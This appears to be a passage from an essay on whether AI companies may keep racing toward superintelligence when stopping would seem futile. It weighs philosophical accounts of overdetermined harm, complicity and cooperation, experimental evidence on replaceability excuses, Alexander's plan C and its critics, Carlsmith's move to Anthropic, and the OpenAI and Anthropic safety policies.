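A company in third place gives no one more time by stopping unless the two ahead of it also stop. If its exit wouldn't lower the risk or influence anyone else, but it is still wrong for the company to keep building, the reason must be something other than the consequences.

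## Whether an act can be wrong if it makes no difference

Even if the first three premises of the futility argument are true of a company in third place, so that stopping would achieve nothing, the argument still depends on premise 4, that no one is required to make a real sacrifice for restraint that makes no difference.

Premise 4 would also excuse a hired killer, even though it sounds reasonable. Suppose someone offers him a million dollars to shoot a man, and he knows for certain that another killer will shoot the same man at the same moment. Refusing would cost him a million dollars and would not prolong the victim's life. Most people would still say he must refuse. If they are right, premise 4 is false as a general rule, and a company that relies on it has to explain how building dangerous AI differs from the shooting.

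### Tiny effects and no effect

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover separated acts that have no effect from acts whose effects are too small to notice. He imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are having lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans and eats it. A week later, the bandits want to do it again but now worry that it is wrong. Nobody can feel the difference that one bean makes, so this time each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go as hungry as before, yet no bandit has noticeably harmed anyone.

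Glover answered with a principle of divisibility, which holds that if it takes a hundred acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of that harm rather than none. On the second raid, each bandit took a hundredth of a lunch from a hundred people, which is as bad as taking one whole lunch. The principle suits harms that build up gradually. Glover did not apply it to all-or-nothing thresholds, such as elections, because an extra vote for a candidate who is already thousands ahead adds nothing to the victory.

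Derek Parfit made a similar point in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers who each leave a different victim in agony by turning a dial a thousand times. They then change the system so that each torturer presses a button that turns the dial once for every one of the thousand victims. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. It would be absurd to conclude that none of them does anything wrong.

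In the unfinished draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) used another case to distinguish tiny effects from no effect. Many wounded men lie in the desert, desperate for water, and each of us can pour a pint into a cart that will carry water to them. My pint would give each man only a drop more, but I should still pour it in. If the cart is already full, however, my pint would make it overflow and give nobody more to drink, so I have no reason to add it.

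When only five companies are developing AI, each is too large for its effects to be imperceptible. If their risks are independent, each company adds noticeably to the total. But if they all use the same flawed method, the fifth adds no risk, so the principle of divisibility, which counts each small contribution as a share of the total harm, gives it no reason to stop.

The principle matters more for an employee. Suppose that the work of 2,000 engineers at a leading company brings an inevitable catastrophe forward by three months. An equal share for each engineer is about an hour. If 8 billion people each lose an hour of life, they lose about a million years in total, as much as 25,000 people would lose if they each died 40 years early. This calculation applies only if the company can't replace the employee. If it would hire someone just as good the next day, her share shrinks towards zero.

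### When the harm would happen anyway

Neither of the two hired killers shortens their victim's life even slightly, because the other's shot would have been enough. Philosophers call a harm like this overdetermined. In 1984, Parfit claimed that an act which harms no one can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm. To avoid blaming uninvolved people, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. That group consists of both killers in this case, and of all five developers in a case where five use the same flawed method.

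Petersson noted in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that this argument depends mainly on intuitions about overdetermined harms. Parfit gave it up in 1988, deciding that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. He still thought the two killers together act wrongly, since together they could have let the man live. But neither killer's act is wrong on its own when judged by its actual results, because neither made things worse.

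Parfit looked for the fault in what each killer knew and did beforehand. If they shot at the same moment by coincidence, each believed that he was ending a life, which is enough to make his act wrong in the ordinary sense. If they had agreed to shoot together, each made it likelier that the other would shoot, so each made a difference at the time of the agreement. The hard case is when each is certain that the other will shoot and has done nothing to encourage it. Parfit said that we then have to ask why they shot. If they were following orders or trying to shield each other from responsibility, they may deserve blame for acting on those motives. *Overdetermination and Obligation*, a book chapter that also rejects Parfit's 1984 view, argues more generally that people's intentions determine whether their acts are wrong or permissible in these cases.

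An account based on intentions fits murderers better than AI companies, since no company intends a catastrophe. The point about agreements applies more easily. A company that has spent years announcing that it will race as long as its rivals do may have helped convince them that they must race too. It can't then treat their racing as independent of its own conduct, even if it is now too late to change their minds.

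None of this explains why a company that encouraged nobody and intends no harm would have to stop. Philosophers have proposed at least four grounds for such a duty.

### A limit on what one does oneself

In his Nobel lecture, the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover generalized this into the principle that there are things a person must not do even if they will happen anyway. This explains why the hired killer must not murder, whatever the other killer plans to do.

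One of Carlsmith's reasons for dropping out, the refusal to destroy humanity oneself, is a constraint of this kind. Mowshowitz is not a deontologist (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results), but agrees that building something that might kill everyone seems "deontologically evil". Mowshowitz says Alexander treats this belief as one of several that could make SURA sensible.

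The main difficulty is that an AI company risks killing people, whereas the hired killer is certain to. A rule against ever risking anyone's death would forbid driving, so the constraint has to allow some risks. We normally decide which ones by asking how large the risk is, what the people exposed to it gain, and whether they would accept it. It also seems fair to ask what would happen to those people otherwise. But if they face exactly the same danger whether or not the company builds its system, building it makes them no worse off, and the futility argument applies again.

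A defender can reply that the size of the risk matters too. On an ordinary trip, a driver's chance of killing someone is well below one in a million. If a driver had a 10% chance of killing a pedestrian on every trip, few of us would excuse him on the grounds that other drivers were just as dangerous and one of them would probably hit the pedestrian anyway. Some executives have put the risk from AI at 10% or more, and someone who builds AI while believing that figure is much closer to that reckless driver than to an ordinary one. The constraint has little force for a developer who sincerely and reasonably puts the risk at one in a million.

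Glover was wary of Solzhenitsyn's principle because a person could use it to keep their own record clean while others suffered for it. That objection is serious when a refusal makes things worse, as it may in Bernard Williams's example of a chemist whose refusal of a weapons job would hand it to a keener colleague. The objection is weaker here because, if stopping changes nothing, only the company loses by it.

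### Complicity

Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Hundreds of bombers set off a firestorm that killed about 25,000 people, and the crew of any one plane could truthfully say that the city would have burned without them. Kutz holds that they were accountable anyway, because anyone who intentionally does their part in a joint project is accountable for the harm the group causes, regardless of how much difference that person made.

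Kutz's account is hard to apply to a race because the competitors have no joint project. The Dresden crews followed one plan and wanted each other to succeed, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each want to win and might be glad if the other stopped. Kutz saw that his account is weaker for people who cause harm together without a shared plan, such as motorists whose exhaust fumes add up. If one company is complicit in what another does, it is probably because of something they do together, like lobbying against a law that would slow them both.

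Complicity fits much better inside a company. An engineer who helps to train a model does intend to take part in a joint project, and she can't escape accountability for it by pointing out that someone else would have taken her job. Under SURA, as Alexander defines it in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, employees should quit whether they work on making AI more capable or on making it safe. Kutz's account suggests a distinction between the two groups, since a safety researcher may intend only to prevent the harm. The distinction is hard to draw in practice, because a company may need the safety work before it can release the model.

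An employee's accountability also depends on the company doing something wrong. If a company is permitted to race when its rivals would race anyway, its staff are not accomplices to a wrong. Complicity therefore can't establish that the company had a duty to stop, only that its staff may share responsibility if it breached that duty.

### A rule for everyone

Immanuel Kant held that we should act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow. Carlsmith gives a version of this as another reason for dropping out: an agent may want to follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow, even if it doesn't expect them to.

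If every developer followed the rule "don't build AI that might kill everyone", nobody would build it. Developers who all followed the rule "build it only if others are building it" might all hold back, but they might also all race without breaking it. A company that wants the race to end therefore has reason to prefer the first rule, at least as a rule for everyone.

But other people may not follow the rule, and Parfit warns that "it can be disastrous to ignore what other people will in fact do". Under the first three premises, this worry doesn't apply, since the company's restraint makes nothing worse for anyone else. The remaining question is why the company should accept a loss to follow a rule that nobody else follows.

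The usual answer is that it is unfair to make an exception for oneself. If everyone else keeps off the grass so that it can grow, and I take a short cut across it, my footsteps do no damage, but I am taking advantage of other people's restraint. That explains well why it would be wrong for a company to race ahead during a global pause. It applies much less to a company that races when everyone else does, because no one else is holding back. Universalization seems weaker the fewer people are cooperating, and the futility argument describes a situation in which no one is.

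### Doing one's part in the best joint plan

Donald Regan, a philosopher and law professor, started from a flaw in act consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), he imagined two people who each have a button and can't communicate. The numbers measure how good each result is for the world as a whole.

| | You push | You don't push |
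|---|---|---|
| **I push** | 10 | 0 |
| **I don't push** | 0 | 6 |

If neither of us pushes, each of us has done the best we could given what the other did, because pushing alone would have lowered the result from 6 to 0. Under act consequentialism, then, neither of us acted wrongly, although we could have had 10 if we had both pushed. The same is true of two countries stuck in a race that is like the stag hunt.

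Regan proposed that each person should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best result, given how those who aren't cooperating behave. This requires each person to be willing to cooperate, find out who else is willing, work out the best plan for that group to follow, and then do their part.

Suppose that three of the five developers are willing to pause and two will race regardless. If each developer poses an independent 10% risk, a joint pause by the three would cut the total risk from 41% to 19%, so Regan's theory would probably require it unless it had worse side effects. If all five share the same flawed method, a pause by three would not lower the risk, and the theory doesn't require one. The best plan for the three might then be to search for the flaw together and publish what they find.

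Regan's duty is to cooperate with whoever else is willing to cooperate. If no one else is, the cooperating group has one member, and the company has to do whatever is best given that everyone else races. If stopping would change nothing, it has no duty to stop. But a company can't know that no one else is willing without checking, and the duty also requires the company to be willing itself. After the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google's AI work agreed with Amodei in September 2026 that development should slow down, none of the four companies could easily claim that it had no one to talk to.

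Parfit thought Regan's theory was very complicated and unnecessary. He thought act consequentialists could simply add that two people who both fail to push have together done wrong, even though each did his best. In practice, he argued, two sensible people would each expect the other to aim for the best outcome, and would do the same. This is a fair argument about two people with two buttons and the same goal, but it is less convincing for companies that have spent years expecting the worst of each other. Parfit admitted that his view would lead both people to the worse result if a joker had convinced each of them that the other wouldn't push.

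He also noticed that the best plan isn't always the one to aim for. In a rescue, two people who can't communicate might save ten lives by both going to one place, ten by both going to a second, or nine by both going to a third. If they go to different places, they save nobody. They should both choose the third place, because it is the only one that stands out. Similarly, developers who want to pause together may do better with a simple line that everyone can recognise than with a slightly safer one that each would draw differently.

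### Small chances of making a difference

In the case so far, the company is certain that stopping would change nothing. Parfit pointed out that if there is even the slightest chance that enough others will also stop, and trying can't make the outcome worse, then an act consequentialist ought to try. He added that this can change if trying does even a little harm when the others don't join in. But when a general stop would prevent extinction, even a tiny chance of one can outweigh the company's losses, unless its exit is just as likely to do harm in some other way.

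Philosophers have argued about this sort of calculation mostly using examples about shoppers. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan considers whether to buy a chicken from a butcher who orders them in batches of 25. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens farmers kill, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A shopper who doesn't know which purchase will trigger the order has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, or one death on average. Kagan thinks that many acts that seem to make no difference are like this.

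Mark Budolfson replied in 2019 that a single purchase is far less likely to affect a farmer's decision than the average suggests, because real supply chains have slack. Shops throw away unsold meat, and wholesalers hold stocks and adjust prices. A shopper may know enough about this to expect almost no effect.

Julia Nefsky questions the assumption that an act has to make a difference in order to help. In *How you can help, without making a difference* (2017), she argues that an act can help if it could be part of what brings about a good result, and if it is still possible that the result won't come about because too few people act that way. Adding a pint of water to a cart for thirsty wounded men can therefore help to relieve their thirst, even if no single pint makes a noticeable difference to any of them. If the cart is certain to fill anyway, adding the pint can't help.

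These arguments work differently when there are five agents instead of five million. Kagan's shopper can use the average effect of a purchase because she doesn't know where hers falls in the batch. A company can see that its four rivals are all racing, so it can't assume a one-in-five chance that its decision is the one that matters. Budolfson's slack also exists in AI, where rivals may buy the chips that a company gives up. But this slack may be easier to see and remove, because a few manufacturers make the chips and a government can track who buys them.

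Nefsky's view comes closest to explaining why a company might stop before it knows whether others will follow. On her view, stopping could help as long as a general pause is possible and might fail because too few companies join it. If it is settled that the rivals will never stop, that condition is not met, and any argument from a small chance of making a difference fails too. Then only a constraint on the company's own conduct, or perhaps a rule that it could will for everyone, could still require it to stop.

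### How people use the excuse

Whatever philosophers conclude, most people seem to act as if futility were at least a partial excuse. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested this on 252 people in Bonn, most of them students. In one version of the experiment, each of 124 people could either save a healthy young mouse and earn nothing, or have it gassed and earn €10. They had already watched a video of mice dying in this way. In the other version, 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. If even one member chose the money, all eight mice died. The members decided at the same time, without knowing what the others would do. (The mice came from laboratories that would otherwise have killed them all, but the participants learned this only afterwards.)

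Of the people who decided alone, 46% chose to kill, compared with 59% of those in groups. All the mice in the 16 groups died. The increase is modest and might be due to chance, though a gap this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. The gap probably understates the excuse's effect, because a group member who chose the money was agreeing to the deaths of eight mice instead of one. Using a model of the choices, Falk and colleagues estimated that only about 9% of people deciding alone would have killed eight mice.

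People took the money more often when they thought their choice was less likely to matter, but they still overestimated that likelihood. A typical participant put the chance that the other seven members would all spare the mice at about 10%. Only 41% of the group members spared them, so the true chance was about 0.2%. If people had known this, even more of them would probably have taken the money.

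People stated these beliefs just after making their choices, so some may have been trying to justify them. But in a second experiment, about giving up €10 so that a children's cancer charity would receive €15, observers with nothing at stake made predictions similar to the participants'. Selfish choices were again more common in groups, and even more common when the groups played a second time. When members chose one after another, almost nobody picked the donation after an earlier member had chosen selfishly.

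But the researchers estimated that about 14% of the people in the mouse experiment would have refused to kill however little their refusal achieved, as Solzhenitsyn's principle would roughly require. People can also believe that someone else would have done the same thing in their place without thinking that this excuses them. Andrew Fastow, Enron's former finance chief, who went to prison for his role in hiding the energy company's losses, said that if he had refused, Enron "would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

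A clear social norm may weaken the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. Bartling and Özdemir gave people chances to take a selfish action that somebody else could take if they didn't. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), an early version of their paper, reported that people were more inclined to act selfishly when someone else could do it instead, but not when a norm classed the action as immoral. The published version (2023) concludes more cautiously that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the excuse.

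*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) reports a less encouraging result. Five buyers and five sellers traded for profit, and every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. When each trader could make at most three of the 15 possible trades, 32% tried to make the trades that earned them next to nothing. When any trader could make all 15, so that others could fill the gap left by anyone who held back, 83% tried. Participants rated trading as about equally inappropriate in both markets, so being replaceable made them more willing to violate the norm without weakening the norm itself.

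The excuse that someone else would do it anyway might also change what people consider acceptable. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) asked 2,414 people in Germany to choose between cheaper products and ones with lower carbon emissions, with a chance that a choice would lead to a real payment or donation to climate projects. Some participants read a reminder that if they didn't take the flight or buy the shirt, someone else might. In preliminary results, these participants made more selfish choices, especially about travel and clothes. They also thought selfish choices were more common, and their views of what was socially acceptable shifted. If the same happens in an AI race, executives who keep saying that their rivals would do it anyway may weaken the disapproval that could have restrained all of them.

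These were small decisions by people with a few euros at stake, and an AI company has far more to lose by holding back. It also has boards, investors and staff who can object. Still, the comparison between the two UNICEF markets suggests that disapproval is not enough when everyone is replaceable. The harmful trades fell when there was a limit on how much each trader could do, so nobody could take over all the trades that someone else had turned down.

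## Racing because the others would do it worse

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with a new doctorate who can't find work. George is in poor health, and his wife supports him and their small children, which strains the whole family. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory won't disappear if George refuses, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal. He wants George to take the job partly because this rival alarms him.

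The older man is making a perversity argument, which gives George a reason to take the job even if he would rather not.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, would say that George should obviously accept. Williams disagreed. He thought each of us has a special responsibility for our own acts, whereas utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. He used "integrity" to mean the connection between a person's actions and the commitments he has built his life around. If George has to set his convictions aside whenever somebody else's plans change which choice has the best effects, other people's projects determine what he does.

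Williams thought that integrity could be outweighed. In his companion example, a traveller called Jim can save 19 captives by shooting a twentieth, and all 20 will die if he refuses. Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot. When the harm is human extinction, a company's choice may be closer to Jim's than to George's. Integrity can also be a reason to take part. Some people join AI companies because preventing an AI catastrophe is their deepest commitment.

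George's case is also stronger than an AI company's in that he would do good by working slowly. A careful AI company has to work fast, because its caution does little good if a careless rival finishes first, and working fast may push everyone else to hurry.

### When a careful racer lowers the risk

Suppose that only the first developer to build superintelligence can cause a catastrophe, because it can then stop the others. A careful company's entry lowers the total risk if

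chance of getting there first × (rivals' risk − own risk) > risk added by speeding everyone up.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the company wins the race and 20% if a rival wins. If the company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it races and has a 30% chance of winning, the risk is 30% of 10% plus 70% of 20%, or 17%, which is 3 percentage points lower. But if the company's presence makes everyone hurry, and this raises the risk by 4 points whoever wins, the total is 21%, and the company should stay out.

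The table shows how many points of added risk would cancel the benefit of racing.

| Chance of getting there first | Rivals 2 points riskier | Rivals 10 points riskier | Rivals 30 points riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 3 | 9 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 6 | 18 |

Staying in the race can still be the better choice on these numbers. Suppose a month of safety work cuts the risk by half a point, as in the earlier example of delay, and a company's exit would give the world three more months. Staying then adds 1.5 points of risk. But if the company has a 30% chance of winning and is 10 points safer than its rivals, staying also removes 3 points, so it is better to stay. Leaving becomes better if the safety gap is below 5 points. For a company already near the front, the argument therefore depends heavily on how much safer it really is. A company deciding whether to enter has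 to count how much it would speed up the race over the years, which could be much more than three months.

How much a careful company lowers the risk by racing depends on who would win in its place. If its 30% chance of winning would pass entirely to a rival only 2 points riskier, racing lowers the overall risk by 0.6 points, even if some other company in the race is very careless. People who make the perversity argument tend to compare the careful company with the worst competitor they can think of, but if the leader dropped out, that might mainly help the company in second place.

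The careful company's case for racing looks weaker if any developer can cause a catastrophe. Two rivals with independent risks of 20% produce a total risk of 36%. If the careful company joins them with an independent risk of only 10%, the total rises to 42.4%, because its models add to the rivals' models instead of replacing them. Its entry could still reduce the total if it made the rivals more careful, but each rival's risk would have to fall from 20% to below about 15.7%.

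Such an influence is possible. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, grants that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Anthropic doesn't have to win to get either benefit. A company slightly behind the leaders could get some of both while doing less to speed up the race.

Being ahead may also give a company money to spend on safety. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that companies reduce risk through expensive measures, such as monitoring their models closely during training or delaying when something looks dangerous, and that they can afford these only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, he argues, the companies behind would catch up, and closer competition would push all of them towards riskier strategies. (Mechanize,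 a company that was hiring software engineers, sponsored the post. Decker says his views are independent of his sponsor.) The mechanism is plausible, but it shows only that a lead makes caution affordable. A company that spends its profits on getting further ahead has not yet used them to reduce risk.

### Plan C and its critics

Scott Alexander's plan C, in *Against SURA* (2026), is for a world in which nobody can get a global pause. The "alignment-pilled" companies, those convinced that aligning AI is a serious problem, would agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasted. Alexander prefers plan A, a global pause that would ideally last for decades. People could use the time to work out how to align AI, make humans more intelligent, or strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely.

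They would spend this time at the very end of the race because their best research assistants would then be nearly superintelligent AI systems. Alexander calls the plan dangerous and says the companies would have to get many subtle points right, but he finds it hard to think of a better one for a world without a global pause. The plan requires careful companies to be far ahead, have good alignment teams and stop when the time comes.

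Alexander objects that SURA damages these preparations. By his account, the AI safety community mostly prepared for plan C until about 2023, when ChatGPT drew public attention to AI and made a global pause look more achievable. He supported the change but thinks it has gone too far. He defines SURA as a demand that companies, employees and countries stop "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". The careful companies would lose their alignment teams if alignment researchers obeyed this demand. If the companies themselves obeyed it, they would lose the lead to companies that might never pause.

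Whether the trade is bad depends on how likely humanity is to survive under plan C. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a global pause, and humanity's chance of survival is 90% with a pause and 40% under plan C. The overall chance of survival is then 50%. If a campaign for unilateral stopping reduced survival under plan C from 40% to 35%, it would have to raise the chance of a global pause to about 27% to compensate. But if plan C offered only an 8% chance of survival and the campaign cut that by the same proportion, to 7%, raising the chance of a pause from 20% to 21% would be enough. People who think plan C is nearly hopeless therefore have little reason to protect it.

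Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and that plan C works in many of the worlds where humanity survives. He calls this Alexander's strongest point, and says he is very uncertain whether plan C is doomed. But he doubts that calls to stop damage it much. Plan C would suffer if every careful company and employee stopped, but nobody expects that. More realistically, a few more people would quit or protest, and Mowshowitz expects reasonable efforts of this kind to help plan C too, though he isn't sure.

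He also points out that the world can follow a mixed strategy without every person following one. Some people can campaign for companies to stop while others prepare in case they don't. This seems right about individuals, but it helps a company less, because a company can't both leave the race and keep its lead. Irving's conditional pause would still let a company try stopping and return if nobody followed.

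### If every side reasons this way

Vitalik Buterin objects to the form of the reasoning. He compares plan C with a jingoistic post by an American technology entrepreneur who openly wanted the United States to dominate AI. Alexander's tone is thoughtful, but Buterin thinks the two plans amount to the same thing: AI is dangerous, "we are the good guys", and so we must get there before the bad guys do.

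Buterin takes his standard from an earlier essay on political argument by Alexander himself, which distinguished weapons that work better for people who are right from weapons that work equally well for anyone. Logical debate favors people who are right, because true claims are easier to support with evidence, while violence works just as well for people who are wrong. Buterin thinks that people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same, and that in most conflicts each side has good reason to believe it is right. A side that shows its opponents no mercy because it is sure of its cause may therefore lead everyone to ruin.

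A careless company that thinks itself careful can use the perversity argument word for word to justify racing, and so can a Chinese laboratory that distrusts the Americans. But this doesn't prove the argument false in every case. If one of five companies really is 10 points safer than the others, its participation may lower the risk. Buterin's objection shows that a company's certainty that it is safer is poor evidence, because the mistaken companies feel certain too.

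Alexander replied that he also favours bargaining first. He wants governments and companies to agree on a mutual pause and, failing that, wants the careful companies to agree on one among themselves. He rejects the idea that, if bargaining fails, people should press the side they favour to surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons. Alexander thinks war is evil, but he would not ask Ukrainian soldiers to desert or arms makers to stop supplying them. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but he would not want one country to give up all of its own while its enemies keep theirs.

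Pace offers two different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them as well. In the other, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because a competitor is building one and the company's own people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety.

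Alexander's cases leave out what makes AI frightening, which is that a careful company may win the race and still kill everyone, itself included. A Ukrainian victory would not endanger the Ukrainians. Nuclear weapons come closer, but a country can keep its bombs for decades without using them, and doing so may deter an attack. Pace's comparisons have a different gap, because the Mexican government can arrest both groups and nobody has that power over AI companies in every country. His example is therefore more useful to a government deciding how to treat a company that claims to be racing for everyone's good. It doesn't help the company decide what to do while no government is willing to stop its rivals.

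### Joining a company one considers dangerous

Carlsmith faced a version of George's choice in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help Anthropic design the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the essay announcing the move, he put the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He thought that cures and economic growth didn't currently justify the risk, and that the only workable justification was the possibility that "someone else will develop it anyways".

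He warned that people can use this justification badly, for example when they really want to be part of the action. His own case for Anthropic is that leading AI companies can do some good things better than outsiders can, such as studying the most advanced models for dangerous behaviour, publishing the results, setting an example for the industry, and supporting regulation with unusual authority. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things and that their value outweighs the harm from its contribution to the race, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He is also wary of any case that relies on Anthropic doing good things that would cripple it commercially.

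Carlsmith tests this by imagining the industry without Anthropic, and he thinks it would be worse. But he adds that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Anthropic has hired so many safety researchers that, without it, more of them might work in governments, universities and other companies. Leaving them out would make Anthropic look better than it is.

In a footnote, Carlsmith asks whether it could be right to work for Anthropic even if the company did more harm than good. Employees usually strengthen whatever their organisation is already doing, so joining a harmful one is normally harmful. A particular job may be an exception, but taking it might still break a moral rule against participating in such work. It might also conflict with a decision theory under which people should act on the policy they would want for everyone whose choices are correlated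 with theirs. Carlsmith leaves these questions open and relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies, such as Evan Hubinger, are right to work there.

In another footnote, Carlsmith considers whether the same decision theory would require Anthropic to shut down. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, perhaps each company should follow the policy that it hopes all of them will follow. Carlsmith replies that some competitors say they will keep racing whatever anyone else does. Their choices don't depend on reasoning like Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't treat its own decision as a decision for them too. This answers the claim that good reasoning by one company would amount to good reasoning by all. It doesn't address Buterin's worry, because a company whose rivals would race anyway can still be wrong to think it is safer than they are.

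One commenter said the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and accused Carlsmith of convoluted reasoning. Another replied that Carlsmith had given the objections and the responses different weights. The first commenter's more useful point was that Carlsmith could have worked for an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator. Carlsmith said he was unsure whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but kept the details of that comparison private. A perversity argument that compares taking a job only with refusing it is incomplete, because George might do more against chemical weapons by campaigning for a ban than by working slowly in a laboratory.

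Carlsmith's situation is more like George's than his employer's is. He might make Claude's guidelines better than the next candidate would have, and doing so doesn't require training a larger model. Researchers who make models more capable have a harder time justifying their work, because their employer has to be safer than its rivals by enough to outweigh how much that work speeds up the race.

### The argument in company policy

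OpenAI wrote a limited version of the perversity argument into its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The framework sets out which safeguards the company requires before it releases a model with dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. A new clause allowed OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argued that such a release could make the world more dangerous and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce that danger.

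The clause applies only if OpenAI rigorously confirms what the rival has done, announces the adjustment publicly, and judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. To avoid a "race to the bottom on safety", OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

Whether this is reasonable depends on the harm. If a rival already gives terrorists detailed instructions for making a weapon, refusing to give them the same instructions may prevent very little. But a model that escapes human control is a new danger, even if a rival's model might escape too. Suppose a rival's release carries an independent 10% risk of catastrophe. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards so that its own risk rose from 1% to 5%, the total risk would rise from 10.9% to 14.5%, even though OpenAI would still be safer than its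 rival. On a strict reading, the condition about overall risk forbids this, but much depends on what counts as a meaningful increase, which OpenAI decides for itself.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also compares OpenAI with whichever company has behaved worst. If every company adopted the same clause, one reckless release could allow all the others to relax their safeguards without breaking their own rules, as long as each stayed slightly more careful than the company responsible.

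Anthropic applies the argument more broadly in its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* than OpenAI does in its clause, which concerns safeguards after a rival's release. Anthropic used the argument to justify dropping its commitment to pause. According to *Time*'s report on the revision, the company promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

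The promise to delay fits the reasoning behind plan C, since a company that is clearly ahead can slow down without handing the race to somebody worse. But leads are usually only a few months long and hard to measure. A company that is level with a rival has no lead to give up, so the promise would not apply in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Matching competitors is also a weak standard if none of them is safe enough.

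### Judging one's own carefulness

In 1981, the psychologist Ola Svenson asked students to compare their driving with that of others in the study. Among the American students, 88% thought they were safer than the median driver. AI executives have stronger reasons than students to think well of themselves, because a company that concluded it was no safer than its rivals would lose its best justification for staying in a profitable race.

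The history of the leading AI companies seems to fit this pattern. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it might be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They helped found OpenAI that year. In 2021, former OpenAI employees who wanted to put more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic, and in 2023 Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI as a safer alternative. Some of these founders may have been right about their rivals, but each new company added a competitor, and the earlier ones stayed in the race.

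In a simple example of how this can go wrong, one company is building superintelligence with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and four others join the race one at a time. Each newcomer also carries a 20% risk but believes its own is 10%. Each also adds a point to the total risk by making everyone hurry. The first newcomer expects an even chance of winning, so it thinks joining will cut the risk by 5 points and add 1. The last has a one-in-five chance, so it thinks joining will cut the risk by 2 points and add 1. Once all four have joined, the risk is 24%, although each of them expected to lower it.

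Even unbiased companies can make a similar mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, explains that when any one of several parties can act alone, the one that acts tends to be the one that most overestimates the benefits. Suppose that entering the race would add 1 point of risk, and that companies' estimates vary randomly around the truth with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each company has about a 31% chance of wrongly concluding that its entry would reduce risk. With five potential entrants, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 84%. A company that is more optimistic than other informed people should therefore lower its estimate of the benefits.

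Outsiders can check some claims about relative safety. In July 2025, a panel of experts convened by the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic an overall grade of C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, and its grades don't translate into percentage points of risk. The grades still suggest that the differences among the leading companies were modest, and that all of them were weakest at planning for the worst outcome.

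CA23 thinks Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways. If so, that counts in Anthropic's favour, but good behaviour in today's models may be weak evidence of how a company would handle superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks Anthropic looks very good if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. In the second case, the careful company might carry a 95% risk and its rivals 97%, so a 30% chance of the careful company winning would reduce the overall risk by only 0.6 percentage points.

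The estimate also has to cover how careful the company will be at the end of the race, when the pressure will be greatest. Carlsmith notes that Anthropic once made sacrifices to avoid pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, but later stopped holding back. He thinks its caution was sincere, which makes the example more worrying for the perversity argument, since it suggests that sincere caution can give way to competition. He had also heard that people at Anthropic were overconfident about how far the company would put safety ahead of ordinary commercial incentives. He couldn't judge this from outside and planned to see for himself.

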